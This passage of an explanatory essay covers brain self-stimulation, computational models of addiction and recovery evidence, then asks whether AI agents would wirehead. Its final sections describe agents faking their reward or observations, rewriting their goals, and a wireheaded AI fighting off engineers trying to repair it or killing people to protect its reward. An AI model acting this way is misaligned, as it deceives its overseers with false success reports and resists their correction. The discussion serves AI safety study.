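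Studies differ on how animals respond when stimulation requires more work. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013) describes mice that pressed a lever to turn on a laser, which activated one group of midbrain cells. When the researchers changed the number of presses required, the mice adjusted how fast they pressed, apparently to keep the rate of stimulation steady, much as rats defend their food intake. The response may depend on which cells the stimulation reaches, or on how much the required number of presses increases.

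Recent experience also matters. Shizgal describes two experiments in which thirsty rats chose between water and stimulation. They chose stimulation if they had just been given some, and water otherwise.

Rats don't always try to get as much current as possible. In a 1959 experiment shown in Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, pressing either of two levers gave the same burst of current, but one lever slightly raised the current for the next burst and the other slightly lowered it. Two rats switched between the levers for hours and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. A reward maximiser would do this only if more current stopped being more rewarding. That is possible, because a stronger current can also reach cells that make the experience unpleasant.

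### Electrodes in people

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, let patients stimulate their own brains as part of their treatment. His paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two of these patients and concludes that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

One man in the group's early work kept pressing a single lever at a steady rate after the researchers had turned the current off, in some cases for 2,000 presses, until they told him to stop. He hadn't eaten for seven hours, and he glanced repeatedly at a tray of attractive food as he pressed. He said later that he'd known he could stop and eat, and he ate heartily once they told him to stop. He may have carried on mainly because he thought the researchers wanted him to, which would make him a poor human parallel to the starving rat. Olds's first rat gave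 up after about seven presses without current.

*Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a 1960s review from the University of Michigan, mentions that some patients reported "extreme euphoria" from electrodes that researchers believed were in the same pathway where rats stimulated themselves at the highest rates. The review also notes that patients' subjective reports were not extensive.

The clearest case of self-neglect is a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports that stimulation gave her erotic sensations and that she came to use it compulsively. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family, according to the passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She developed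 a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. She also had attacks of anxiety and long periods of almost complete inactivity.

This woman fits the earlier definition of addiction, and her requests for help suggest that she still had other goals but was failing to act on them. Portenoy and colleagues conclude that the case "establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation", but a single case doesn't show how common such addiction is. Mind Hacks mentions a similar report from 2005.

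Other patients seem to have benefited. Olds wrote that people with electrodes, including some cancer patients who had relied on morphine, were happier and deteriorated less than people on drugs, though he gave no figures. More recently, doctors have stimulated the medial forebrain bundle to treat severe depression that hadn't responded to other treatments. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) draws on research with self-stimulating rodents to explain why this can relieve depression.

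Treating people by stimulating the bundle that made rats give up food is less alarming than it may seem, because Rossi and Stutz's rats ate normally when the same current arrived without their pressing for it, and doctors usually decide how much current a patient gets. A treatment that steadily improves someone's mood doesn't reward them for skipping meals. The woman in Portenoy's report, however, controlled the current with a dial, and each turn could bring an immediate reward.

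### Wanting without liking

Olds called the sites he had found "pleasure centers", on the natural assumption that an animal works hard for something because it feels good. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson dispute that assumption. They argue that separate brain processes produce wanting, the drive to get something, and liking, the enjoyment of having it. The two usually occur together, but an electrode might increase wanting alone.

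To test this, researchers need a measure of liking that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works, so Berridge used facial reactions. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In 1991, he and Elliot Valenstein studied rats that ate more when current reached the hypothalamus. If the current made food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more during stimulation. They didn't, and if anything showed more signs of dislike.

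Berridge and Robinson also studied rats that had lost nearly all of their dopamine, a chemical messenger important in motivation. These rats made no effort to eat and would have starved surrounded by food, but they still licked their lips normally when researchers put sugar in their mouths. So liking can survive when wanting is almost gone, and the 1991 experiment suggests that wanting can also grow without any increase in liking. However, a facial reaction is only indirect evidence of what a rat feels.

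People can report their feelings directly. Shizgal describes a 1991 study in which heroin users worked hard for low doses of morphine that they rated zero for liking. They also rated salt water zero but didn't work for it.

Shizgal explains this result differently from Berridge and Robinson. In his view, a single signal makes an animal continue or stop what it's doing, and people feel it as pleasure or suffering only if it gets enough attention. A low dose of morphine might produce a signal strong enough to guide action but too weak to notice. This fits the finding that at higher doses the users' ratings matched their behaviour. On Shizgal's account, strong stimulation should usually feel good, as the reports of euphoria suggest. Berridge and Robinson's account allows for intense craving with little or no pleasure. On either account, a high rate of pressing doesn't prove that an animal is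 enjoying itself.

It is also uncertain which brain cells produce the craving. Berridge and Robinson link wanting closely to dopamine, but *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* (2020) argues that dopamine cells aren't necessary for the pursuit of stimulation. That complicates the biology more than the distinction between wanting and liking, which rests on behaviour.

The builder's imaginary button gave her satisfaction, but a real electrode might make her press all evening for something she hardly enjoyed. Someone counting the presses couldn't tell the two cases apart. Pressing could then be a mistake even for a person whose only final goal was pleasure.

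## How do drugs displace a person's other goals, and do those goals come back?

Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine without an electrode. They are far more common than brain implants, so researchers know much more about how people come to depend on them and how they stop. Two mathematical models explain how a drug could gain value until it outweighs everything else a person cares about. But rats usually give up drugs when they can have something else they like, and most people with an addiction eventually quit. Their other goals seem to survive more often than people commonly believe.

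### Learning from surprises

Both models assume that animals learn from prediction errors, which are the differences between the reward they get and the reward they expected. Suppose a café opens near the builder's site. She expects little from it, but the coffee is excellent, so the next day she expects more. After a week she expects exactly what she gets, so the error is zero and her expectation stops changing. If the café then switches to cheaper beans and the coffee gets worse, the error becomes negative and her expectation falls.

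The neuroscientist David Redish used this theory in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004). He writes the error, δ, as follows:

δ = γ^d × (R + V_next) − V_now

R is the reward the agent gets on entering a new situation, and V_next is the value it expects from there on. V_now is the value it expected in the situation it just left. γ is between 0 and 1, and raising it to the power of the delay d makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the agent adds a fraction of the error to V_now, so value spreads backwards from a reward to whatever leads to it. The builder, for example, starts to look forward to the street the café is on.

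Recordings from animals fit this theory well. Dopamine cells fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once a sound reliably predicts the reward, they fire when the sound plays instead of when the reward arrives. Many neuroscientists therefore think these bursts carry the prediction error.

### A drug that always seems better than expected

Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not anything good has happened. Redish proposed that the brain treats this extra dopamine as a prediction error that no amount of learning can cancel. He added a term, D, for the drug's effect:

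δ = max{γ^d × (R + V_next) − V_now + D, D}

The error is now the larger of the two quantities in the braces, so it is never less than D. In Redish's simulations, the drug gave an ordinary reward of 1 and had a D of 0.025. The table below uses those numbers and assumes no delay, nothing of value afterwards, and an agent that adds half of each error to its stored value.

| Times taken | Learned value of an ordinary reward | Learned value of the drug |
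|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.18 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 7.18 |

For the first few doses, the drug acts like any other reward of the same size. By the sixth, its learned value has passed 1. An ordinary reward would then produce a negative error, which would pull the value back down, but the drug still produces a positive error of 0.025, so its value rises by 0.0125 with every dose. If time with friends has a learned value of 2, the drug overtakes it at the 86th dose, although the drug is only about half as rewarding.

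The builder's stored value of 90 for satisfaction was once correct but went out of date. In Redish's model, the drug's value gets less accurate each time the agent takes the drug. The agent's other values don't change, so it still values its friends at 2, but it now values the drug more.

Alternatives still matter in this model, because the agent chooses each action with a probability that depends on its value. It will therefore sometimes choose a large enough alternative, even over a drug with a very high value. Redish thought this might explain why paying people to stay off drugs works, but only imperfectly, since the payment is fixed while the drug's value keeps growing. He predicted that payments would work best early on.

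A drug's cost should also matter less as the drug's value grows. In the simulations, rising cost reduced drug-taking only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of ordinary rewards. But this comparison depends on the ordinary reward chosen. Hursh and Natelson's rats, which had to earn all their food by pressing a lever, barely ate less when food took more presses.

Redish contrasts his model with the economists' theory of "rational addiction", in which a user weighs the consequences and keeps using because the pain of quitting comes sooner than the benefits. Under that theory, addicts choose what best satisfies their preferences, whereas Redish's agent mistakenly chooses a smaller reward over larger ones. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) adapted his model to a program that plays the video game Snake.

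### The blocking test

One of Redish's predictions already had some support. If cocaine always produces a positive error, experienced rats should release dopamine both at the signal that cocaine is coming and when it arrives. With an ordinary reward, the second release should disappear. Redish cites a 2003 experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which rats released dopamine at both moments.

A more demanding prediction involved an effect called blocking. If a tone already predicts food and an experimenter then adds a light to the tone, animals learn little about the light because the food is no surprise. If the reward is cocaine instead, there should always be some prediction error left to learn from, so rats should learn about the light too.

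Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (2007) and found that blocking occurred with cocaine, as it does with ordinary rewards. This counts against the idea that cocaine produces a fresh surprise every time, and suggests that the drug's learned value eventually settles.

Redish partly expected this, writing in 2004 that unlimited growth was very unlikely because the brain adapts to repeated doses. He also tried a version where each dose made dopamine 1% less effective. The values stayed finite, and the agent behaved much the same. In *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction*, Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) revised the model so that long exposure raises the level of reward the brain treats as normal. Their version allows for blocking with cocaine.

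Other measurements suggest that long-term use disturbs learning more broadly. *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019), from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), describes a study that recorded from dopamine cells in rats that had been taking cocaine. The cells responded weakly and at imprecise times to unexpected rewards, and they didn't go quiet when an expected reward failed to come. An animal with this problem would be slow to learn that something was no longer worthwhile.

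Rutgers University's *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles* reports on a study by Anna Konova and colleagues of people with chronic cocaine addiction. The study's abstract reports weaker prediction errors in these people, though researchers had long expected larger ones. Both results suggest that an inflated drug value isn't the whole problem, but neither directly refutes Redish, since his extra term applies only when the drug arrives.

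### When habits and plans disagree

Redish's agent has a single value for the drug, so it can't both pursue the drug and judge it a mistake. People with addictions often do both. The heroin users in the 1991 morphine study, for example, worked hard for doses they rated zero for liking.

In *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, Keramati and Gutkin (2013) explain this with a model agent that has a separate set of values for each level of a task. A plan such as making tea breaks down into steps such as boiling water, and the steps break down into movements. The plan level learns fast because it treats a whole activity as one step. Each lower level learns faster by drawing partly on the value one level up. Keramati and Gutkin propose that dopamine connections in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, pass this information down, and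 that a drug adds a bias each time they do.

In their simulations, an ordinary reward such as food ends up with a value of 10 at every level. Suppose a drug also has a value of 10 at the top level, there are five levels, and the drug adds a bias of 4 at each step down. Its values are then 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26. If a punishment of 16 follows the drug, as it does in the simulations, its value falls to −6 at the top but only to 10 at the bottom. The agent then plans to avoid the drug but is still inclined by habit to take it. If the same punishment follows food, the value falls to −6 at every level and the agent stops seeking food.

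In the model, the level with the most certain value estimates controls what the agent does. At first that is planning, which learns faster, but after long practice the habits' estimates become more precise and habits take over. If punishment comes early, planning leads the agent to stop taking the drug before a strong habit forms. Punishment has little effect once habits are in control. This matches experiments in which animals kept seeking a drug despite punishment only after they had taken it for a long time.

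The model also accounts for blocking, because the drug's value does settle at each level. It also fits a 2012 experiment by Willuhn and colleagues on rats taking cocaine over three weeks. A cue for cocaine soon triggered dopamine release in the lower part of the striatum, which the model links to plans. Only after extensive training did it trigger release in the upper, outer part, which the model links to habits. This later response did not develop when the researchers had damaged the lower part on the same side of the brain.

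Keramati and Gutkin suggest that treatment can let a person's plans guide their behavior again without erasing the habit. Stress or a single dose might then weaken the plans' influence and cause a relapse. On this account, the person's plans still include their other goals throughout the addiction, but the person has trouble acting on them.

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that the model leaves a good deal out. Its main results come from a single simulated animal. Willuhn's rats also hadn't taken cocaine long enough to become compulsive, so their dopamine responses don't show that habits had taken over. Gambling is hard to explain with either this model or Redish's, because it puts no drug into the brain. *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, a 2025 review, argues that models of this type assume addiction is a brain disease, and that this assumption may not fit how people live with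 addiction.

### What animals choose when they have an alternative

If a drug's value outweighed all others, an addicted animal would choose it whatever else was available. Most experiments couldn't test this because, as *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* points out, the animals could usually only take the drug or do nothing.

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose eight times a day between pressing one lever for an injection of cocaine and another for 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. The rats weren't hungry or thirsty, and they had tried each lever twice earlier in the session. 94% of them preferred the sweet water. Rats that had to choose between cocaine and plain water preferred the cocaine, so they did value it.

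Lenoir and colleagues looked for conditions that would reverse the result. They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, and they required more presses for both rewards. The rats still preferred the sweet water each time.

The most important test used 11 rats that had already had access to cocaine for six hours a day over about three weeks. During that time, their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams, an increase that researchers regard as a hallmark of addiction. When given the choice, none of these rats ended up preferring cocaine.

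Redish's model has trouble explaining this result. Cocaine raises dopamine in the striatum far more than sweet water does, yet the rats chose the water. A textbook supplement from Oxford University Press describes later work in which rats took almost 1,300 doses and still pressed more for the sweet solution when neither reward was available. That makes it harder to defend the model by saying that sweet water is a very large reward and the earlier rats hadn't taken enough cocaine to overtake it. With the numbers in the table above, 1,300 doses would have pushed the drug's value above 17. The value would be lower if the rats learned more slowly, but they showed no sign of the predicted shift.

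In earlier experiments, by contrast, most monkeys chose high doses of cocaine over food, even as they lost a lot of weight. Lenoir and colleagues note that the food was usually dry and barely sweet, and that in some studies it took ten times as much effort to get as the cocaine. They also acknowledge that primates may be more vulnerable to cocaine than rats are.

Company draws rats away from drugs at least as well as sugar does. Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, let rats choose between a drug (heroin or methamphetamine) and time with another rat. The rats consistently chose company. NIDA (2018) points out that even experienced drug takers did so. Rats that scored high on a test modelled on the psychiatric criteria for addiction also chose company. *What does a dollar mean to you?*, a 2025 paper on treatment, describes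 a similar result with cocaine from 2021, in which every rat chose company every time unless the researchers delayed it or punished the choice.

*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the competition takes place partly among dopamine cells. Male rats that spent 30 minutes with two young rats before a relapse test looked for cocaine or heroin less than rats that had spent the time alone. Toy rats and anaesthetised rats had no such effect.

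Zheng and colleagues also tracked 380 dopamine cells and found that 22% responded only when the rat was seeking cocaine, 17% only when it touched another rat, and 9% in both situations. The first two groups inhibited each other. In these rats, at least, the response to other rats was still there after ten days of taking cocaine and several weeks without it, and it could suppress the response to the drug.

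An alternative reward doesn't always outweigh the drug. *Sweet-liking and sugar supplementation as innovative components in substance use disorder treatment*, a 2025 review, mentions a minority of rats that kept choosing alcohol over something sweet. In the mouse study *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction*, four more sessions of cocaine undid the protective effect of company. In *Exposure to sucrose during periods of withdrawal does not reduce cocaine-seeking behavior*, rats that drank sugar water while off cocaine sought the drug just as much afterwards.

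Timing may matter most for people. Venniro and colleagues found that company protected rats less when it was delayed or paired with punishment. A caged rat can get company within seconds of pressing a lever, but the builder's bridge takes two years to finish, and the friends she has neglected may be angry when she calls.

### How many people recover?

Many people with an addiction stop when their circumstances change. In the best-known example, the sociologist Lee Robins followed up American soldiers who returned from Vietnam in the early 1970s. About a fifth of the soldiers had become addicted to heroin or other opiates there. Of those, only about 5% were addicted again within ten months of coming home, and about 12% relapsed within three years. Leaving Vietnam took away cheap heroin, the war and the company of other users all at once, so the study can't show which of them mattered most.

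Recovery is also common among people who stay where they are, though it can take many years. In *Probability and Predictors of Remission* (2011), Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated from a large US survey that about 84% of people who had ever been dependent on nicotine would eventually stop being dependent, compared with about 91% for alcohol, 97% for cannabis and 99% for cocaine. Half of those dependent on cocaine had recovered within about five years, but for alcohol it took about 14 years and for nicotine about 26.

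These figures are probably too optimistic, because a household survey misses people who have died and many who are homeless or in prison, and someone who has recovered may relapse later. The estimates still rule out the idea that addiction is usually permanent.

Treatment can also create an alternative on purpose. In contingency management, patients receive money or vouchers when a test shows that they haven't used the drug. In an early trial in 1994, Higgins and colleagues gave counselling to 40 people dependent on cocaine. Half could also earn vouchers for clean urine samples during the first 12 weeks. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24-week programme, compared with 40% of the others. The voucher group's longest period without cocaine averaged about 12 weeks, compared with 6 weeks for the others.

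A modest voucher probably could not keep people off cocaine, even for a while, if the drug had destroyed their interest in everything else. But the benefit tends to shrink after the payments stop. To stay off the drug, a person needs something that lasts, such as a job or a family.

### Disease, choice or purpose?

People who accept all this evidence still disagree about what addiction is. Redish (2021) writes in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that early definitions treated addiction as a moral failing due to a lack of will, which didn't lead to reliable treatments. Later definitions called it a disease. Zheng and colleagues take this view, describing addiction as a chronic, relapsing brain disorder in which drugs hijack the systems that normally pursue natural rewards. The disease view fits the facts that long-term drug use changes the brain and that relapse is common, and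 it seems to call for treatment instead of blame.

The psychologist Gene Heyman rejects this view in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), arguing that addiction is a choice rather than a disease (reviewed in Lewis, 2011, *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"*). His main evidence is that most addicts quit, often without treatment and for ordinary reasons such as money, family or the law, whereas such reasons don't make people recover from a disease like Alzheimer's. He also argues that a change in the brain doesn't prove disease, because all learning changes the brain.

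Heyman thinks people can reach a bad result through a series of choices that each look reasonable. Suppose that after a sober month, an evening of drinking is worth 12 to the builder and an evening with friends is worth 10. After a month of heavy drinking, tolerance has cut the value of drinking to 6, and neglect has cut the value of seeing friends to 4. On any single evening, drinking is worth 2 more than seeing friends. But drinking every night gets her only 6 a night, while seeing her friends every night gets her 10. She will keep drinking unless she compares whole months instead of single evenings.

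A defender of the disease view could reply that not all diseases resemble Alzheimer's. People with diabetes also respond to incentives when they decide what to eat, and they are still ill. The people who never recover may also differ from those who do, and surveys don't count them accurately. Heyman's strongest point is the narrower one that if people can stop when the stakes are high enough, addiction doesn't remove their ability to act on their other goals, even if it makes doing so much harder.

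The philosopher Hanna Pickard agrees that addicts usually keep some control, but thinks both accounts neglect what the drug does for the person. In *The Purpose in Chronic Addiction* (2012), she argues that many long-term addicts use drugs to relieve distress. They often have psychiatric problems, and they may have little to look forward to if they stop. The drug then serves one of their goals, relief from suffering, while setting back their other goals. Telling such people to compare whole months instead of single evenings won't help if a sober month also looks unbearable.

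Pickard's account fits the animal experiments well. A rat alone in a cage with only a drug lever takes a lot of the drug, but it usually doesn't if it can open a door to another rat. Pickard's account also explains why recovery rates could be high overall and low among people with few alternatives. The three accounts may each describe some addicts better than others. A man who smokes out of habit and wishes he didn't resembles Keramati and Gutkin's agent, while a woman who drinks to forget a trauma fits Pickard's description.

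### Willing and unwilling addicts

None of this settles whether an addict's goals have changed. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes between wanting something and wanting to act on that desire. His unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants not to take it. He wants to act on the desire to abstain, but the craving is too strong. A willing addict has the same craving but is glad of it, and would try to restore it if it began to fade.

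An unwilling addict and a willing addict may behave identically. The unwilling addict's goals are displaced, because he still has them but fails to act on them. Keramati and Gutkin's model, in which a person plans to avoid the drug but seeks it out of habit, describes him well. The willing addict no longer has that conflict. If he came to welcome his craving only because the drug damaged his judgement, this is goal corruption. But it's much less obvious that his goals were corrupted if he thought clearly beforehand and decided he wanted this life.

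Frankfurt also describes a "wanton" addict, who has cravings but no view about which of them to act on. Rats are presumably like this. Experiments on rats can show that an interest in sugar or company survives heavy drug use, but not whether an addict's deeper commitments do.

The human evidence here is better, but still indirect. The soldiers who stopped using heroin at home didn't try to get their cravings back, whereas Frankfurt's willing addict would have. People who ask a clinic for help, or pay to have their drug kept out of reach, are evidently unwilling addicts too. But a person can also change from one kind of addict to the other. Someone who fails for ten years to stop drinking may eventually decide that they never cared much about their career. They might be right, or they might have changed their opinion because the failure was painful. If they recover and take up the career again,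 an observer still can't easily tell whether an old goal has returned or a new one has formed.

### Wanting an AI companion more while liking it less

Conversation with an AI system is useful for testing whether wanting and liking diverge in the general population, because it involves no drug and researchers can adjust it precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to create five settings, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each person to one setting, and to conversations about either personal matters or politics.

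People's liking for the warm versions faded. After the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. Moderately warm versions were the most popular, and the warmest version put some people off.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and these ratings rose by about 2 points a week overall and somewhat faster with warmer versions of the model. People who had talked to a warm version were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. At the end of the study, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the model.

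The researchers then sorted all participants into four groups by how their own ratings had changed. For 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. Because everyone had to go into a group, small or random changes would put some people into this one. The comparison between versions is more informative. For about every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern, and this rose to one more in 11 when the warm version also discussed personal matters.

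A month of warm conversation had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues therefore think that displacement, in which heavy use crowds out healthier activities, may describe the risk better than addiction does. The study partly supports this idea, since people came to want the conversations more without benefiting from them. But they talked at the researchers' request, for at most ten minutes a day, and the study didn't measure what they would otherwise have done with the time. Finding out whether people start seeing less of their friends would take a longer trial in which they can talk for as long as they like.

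## Would an agent that foresees wireheading choose it?

A rat can't know what a lever will do to its brain before pressing it for the first time, and people who try cocaine may badly misjudge how much they will come to want it. An AI that understood its own design might avoid that mistake by working out what wireheading would do to it before deciding whether to go ahead. Its decision would depend on how it judges possible futures.

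### A thousand vaccines or a million points

Suppose an AI runs a vaccine factory, and a counter in its memory adds one point for every vaccine it makes. The AI correctly predicts that if it works normally this month, it will make 1,000 vaccines and the counter will read 1,000. It also knows that it could instead rewire itself so that the counter reads 1,000,000, and that it would then be completely satisfied and make no vaccines.

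| What the agent compares | If it works | If it rewires itself | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines made | 1,000 | 0 | Work |
| Reading on the counter | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Rewire |
| Satisfaction of its future self | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Rewire |

An agent that judges outcomes by the number of vaccines refuses to wirehead because the million points have no value to it, but a reward maximiser accepts because the new reading is a thousand times better by its standards.

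An agent that chooses based on how satisfied it will be afterwards also accepts wireheading, even if it cares about vaccines today. It mistakenly lets a changed version of itself judge the result. The bridge builder would make the same mistake if she took a pill because it would make her feel proud of a bridge she had never built.

According to Tomasik (2014), whether an agent would choose wireheading depends on whether it scores an action by the standards it has before acting or by those it will have afterwards. An agent gains nothing by changing its standards if it uses the current ones, but if it uses the later ones, it can choose an action that rewrites them to give that same action the highest possible score. He calls his argument speculative and adds that real AIs may wirehead more often than it suggests.

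Many agents, including people, care about other things besides their own pleasure. Tomasik represents this as a weighted sum. A parent, for example, might give a weight of 1 to their own happiness and 0.5 to each child's. He uses the sum to explain why people would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives its user a perfectly happy illusion. They would refuse because the machine would satisfy only one part of the sum.

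However, an agent like this refuses to rewire itself only if it values the results of working more. Suppose the vaccine AI values each vaccine at 1 and each point on the counter at 0.002. Working is then worth 1,000 + 2 = 1,002 and rewiring is worth 2,000, so it rewires itself. If it valued each point at 0.001, working would be worth 1,001 and rewiring 1,000, so it would refuse. When the counter can go this high, even a small value per point can outweigh everything else the agent values.

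### Arguments that it would refuse

Some people have argued that an AI must wirehead, no matter what its designers tell it to do. They claim the system will care more about the code that registers a success than about the success itself, so any indicator of success becomes its real goal. If that were true, nobody could build an agent that really cared about vaccines.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI could register a success by conscious thought, without an automatic signal like human pleasure. He also says the argument leads to an endless regress. If a mind always confuses success with its indicator, it should also confuse the indicator with whatever indicates that. For example, a mind that filled whole solar systems with memory to store an ever larger pleasure count could instead merely believe that the count was growing.

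The regress shows that indicators don't automatically become goals, though a designer can still build a reward maximiser.

Yudkowsky's most important reply is that an AI judges possible futures by the goals it has now. If it pictures a future in which its goal system has broken down and is flooding it with pleasure, it reacts with alarm, because it sees the short circuit as a flaw in a system meant to achieve those goals.

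The vaccine AI already wants vaccines, so it has a good reason to protect the part of its memory that stores this goal. Similarly, Yudkowsky can refuse a lobotomy because he values his intelligence, even though he uses his frontal lobes to make the decision. Neither case is circular, unlike Yudkowsky's example of a man who says he cares about hamburgers because he would otherwise have fewer of them in his collection.

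In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) also expects almost all advanced systems to protect their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he imagines a machine that wants to win as many chess games as possible and keeps count of its wins in memory. It could raise the count directly. But if it correctly represents what winning is, it will foresee that it would then spend its time raising a number instead of playing chess, and it will work hard to avoid this.

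It is harder to explain why an agent wouldn't tamper with its senses, since it knows the world only through them. Yampolskiy quotes Daniel Dewey's answer that the agent's history would contain evidence of the tampering. If the vaccine AI taped a picture of full crates over its camera, it would know it had done so, and what the camera then showed wouldn't count toward a properly designed goal. Such a goal is hard to design, because it has to account for every way the senses could mislead the AI.

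### Doubts about prediction and self-control

Yampolskiy reports a consensus that sufficiently advanced machines would refuse to wirehead, but he isn't convinced. He discusses Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Yampolskiy objects that Gandhi somehow knows exactly what the pill does. Someone who found a pill in real life could analyse its chemistry but could hardly predict all its effects.

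He then imagines a machine that judges changes to itself correctly 99% of the time. Since it would make trillions of decisions a second, he concludes that it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on. This exaggerates the danger, because most of those decisions wouldn't involve changing its own goals, and some of its errors would be refusals of harmless changes.

An agent that would never choose to wirehead could still end up wireheaded by taking risks that were worthwhile by its own standards. Suppose the vaccine AI makes 1,000 vaccines, and an upgrade would let it make 5% more, with a 1% chance of corrupting its goals so that it makes none. Its expected output with the upgrade is 0.99 × 1,050, or about 1,040, so it accepts. After 69 upgrades with the same risk, its goals have only about a 50% chance of being intact, even though it judged the odds correctly each time.

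Bill Hibbard proposed defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the outside world, and he accepts that this requires an accurate model. But he argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an inaccurate model would cause much simpler disasters before it led to wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This fairly answers the claim that wireheading is a special weakness of agents with model-based goals. However, a corrupted goal may be harder to notice than a gunshot, because the AI could go on reporting success.

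Yudkowsky suggests that an AI that can't yet predict the effects of changing its goal system should assume any such change is probably harmful, and relax this assumption only as its predictions improve. This should prevent many early mistakes, provided the AI doesn't overestimate how well it can predict.

An agent can also go wrong by planning over too short a period, like the builder who planned only one day ahead. Suppose a change would let the vaccine AI make 2,000 vaccines this month and none afterwards. If it plans only one month ahead, it accepts the change, because it would otherwise make 1,000 vaccines in that time. If it plans three months ahead, it refuses, because it would otherwise make 3,000.

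Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its design might decide that its overall aim was to fulfil goals in general, and so replace a hard goal with an easy one. This would appeal to an agent whose designers told it to maximise its own score but didn't specify that the score must come from its present goals. It wouldn't appeal to an agent that wants vaccines, because pursuing an easier goal wouldn't produce any.

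Some people knowingly take addictive drugs, which may seem puzzling if foresight protects an agent. Yampolskiy explains this by saying that people have no explicit final goal, so wireheading is as reasonable as anything else for someone without a real purpose. He thinks a person with a cause they would never give up is practically immune. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as the lives of Gandhi and Mother Teresa, and his theory doesn't explain Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who foresees the harm but takes the drug out of habit. The arguments for refusal depend on the assumption that whatever foresees the harm also makes the decision.

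### A box that falsifies observations

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask which kinds of agent would deceive their own senses if they could. They imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and the world, which the agent can program in any way to alter what it observes. At first, the box passes observations on unchanged.

Ring and Orseau consider four versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience. The versions differ mainly in their goals.

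The reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximize reward, which it receives as a number between 0 and 1 along with its other observations. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 every time. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of 0.5 if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most 0.5P + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better whenever P is above 2/3.

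For the goal-seeking agent, success loses half its value with each step of delay, but the agent judges success only by its observations. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and using the box to fake the right observations takes three, the agent will try the box even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists. An agent that wants to see 1,000 vaccines would behave this way, whereas the vaccine AI that refuses to rewire itself wants the vaccines to exist.

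The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly, so it makes the box produce something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as it can. It learns nothing about the world beyond the box from observations it has made up, so it has no lasting use for them.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest that this design may suit a general AI best. But such an agent would make vaccines only if it could learn something by doing so. Ring and Orseau's arguments are partly informal, and they present most of their results as "statements" rather than theorems.

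They compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still see and reason clearly while falsifying its reward, which could make it dangerous. In another version of the setup, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. An agent with a permanent reward of 1 could then lose that reward if its code changed, and under certain conditions its best strategy is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. A wireheaded vaccine AI might therefore fight off any engineer who tried to repair it. The dangers in Yampolskiy's survey include a machine that kills people to protect its reward.

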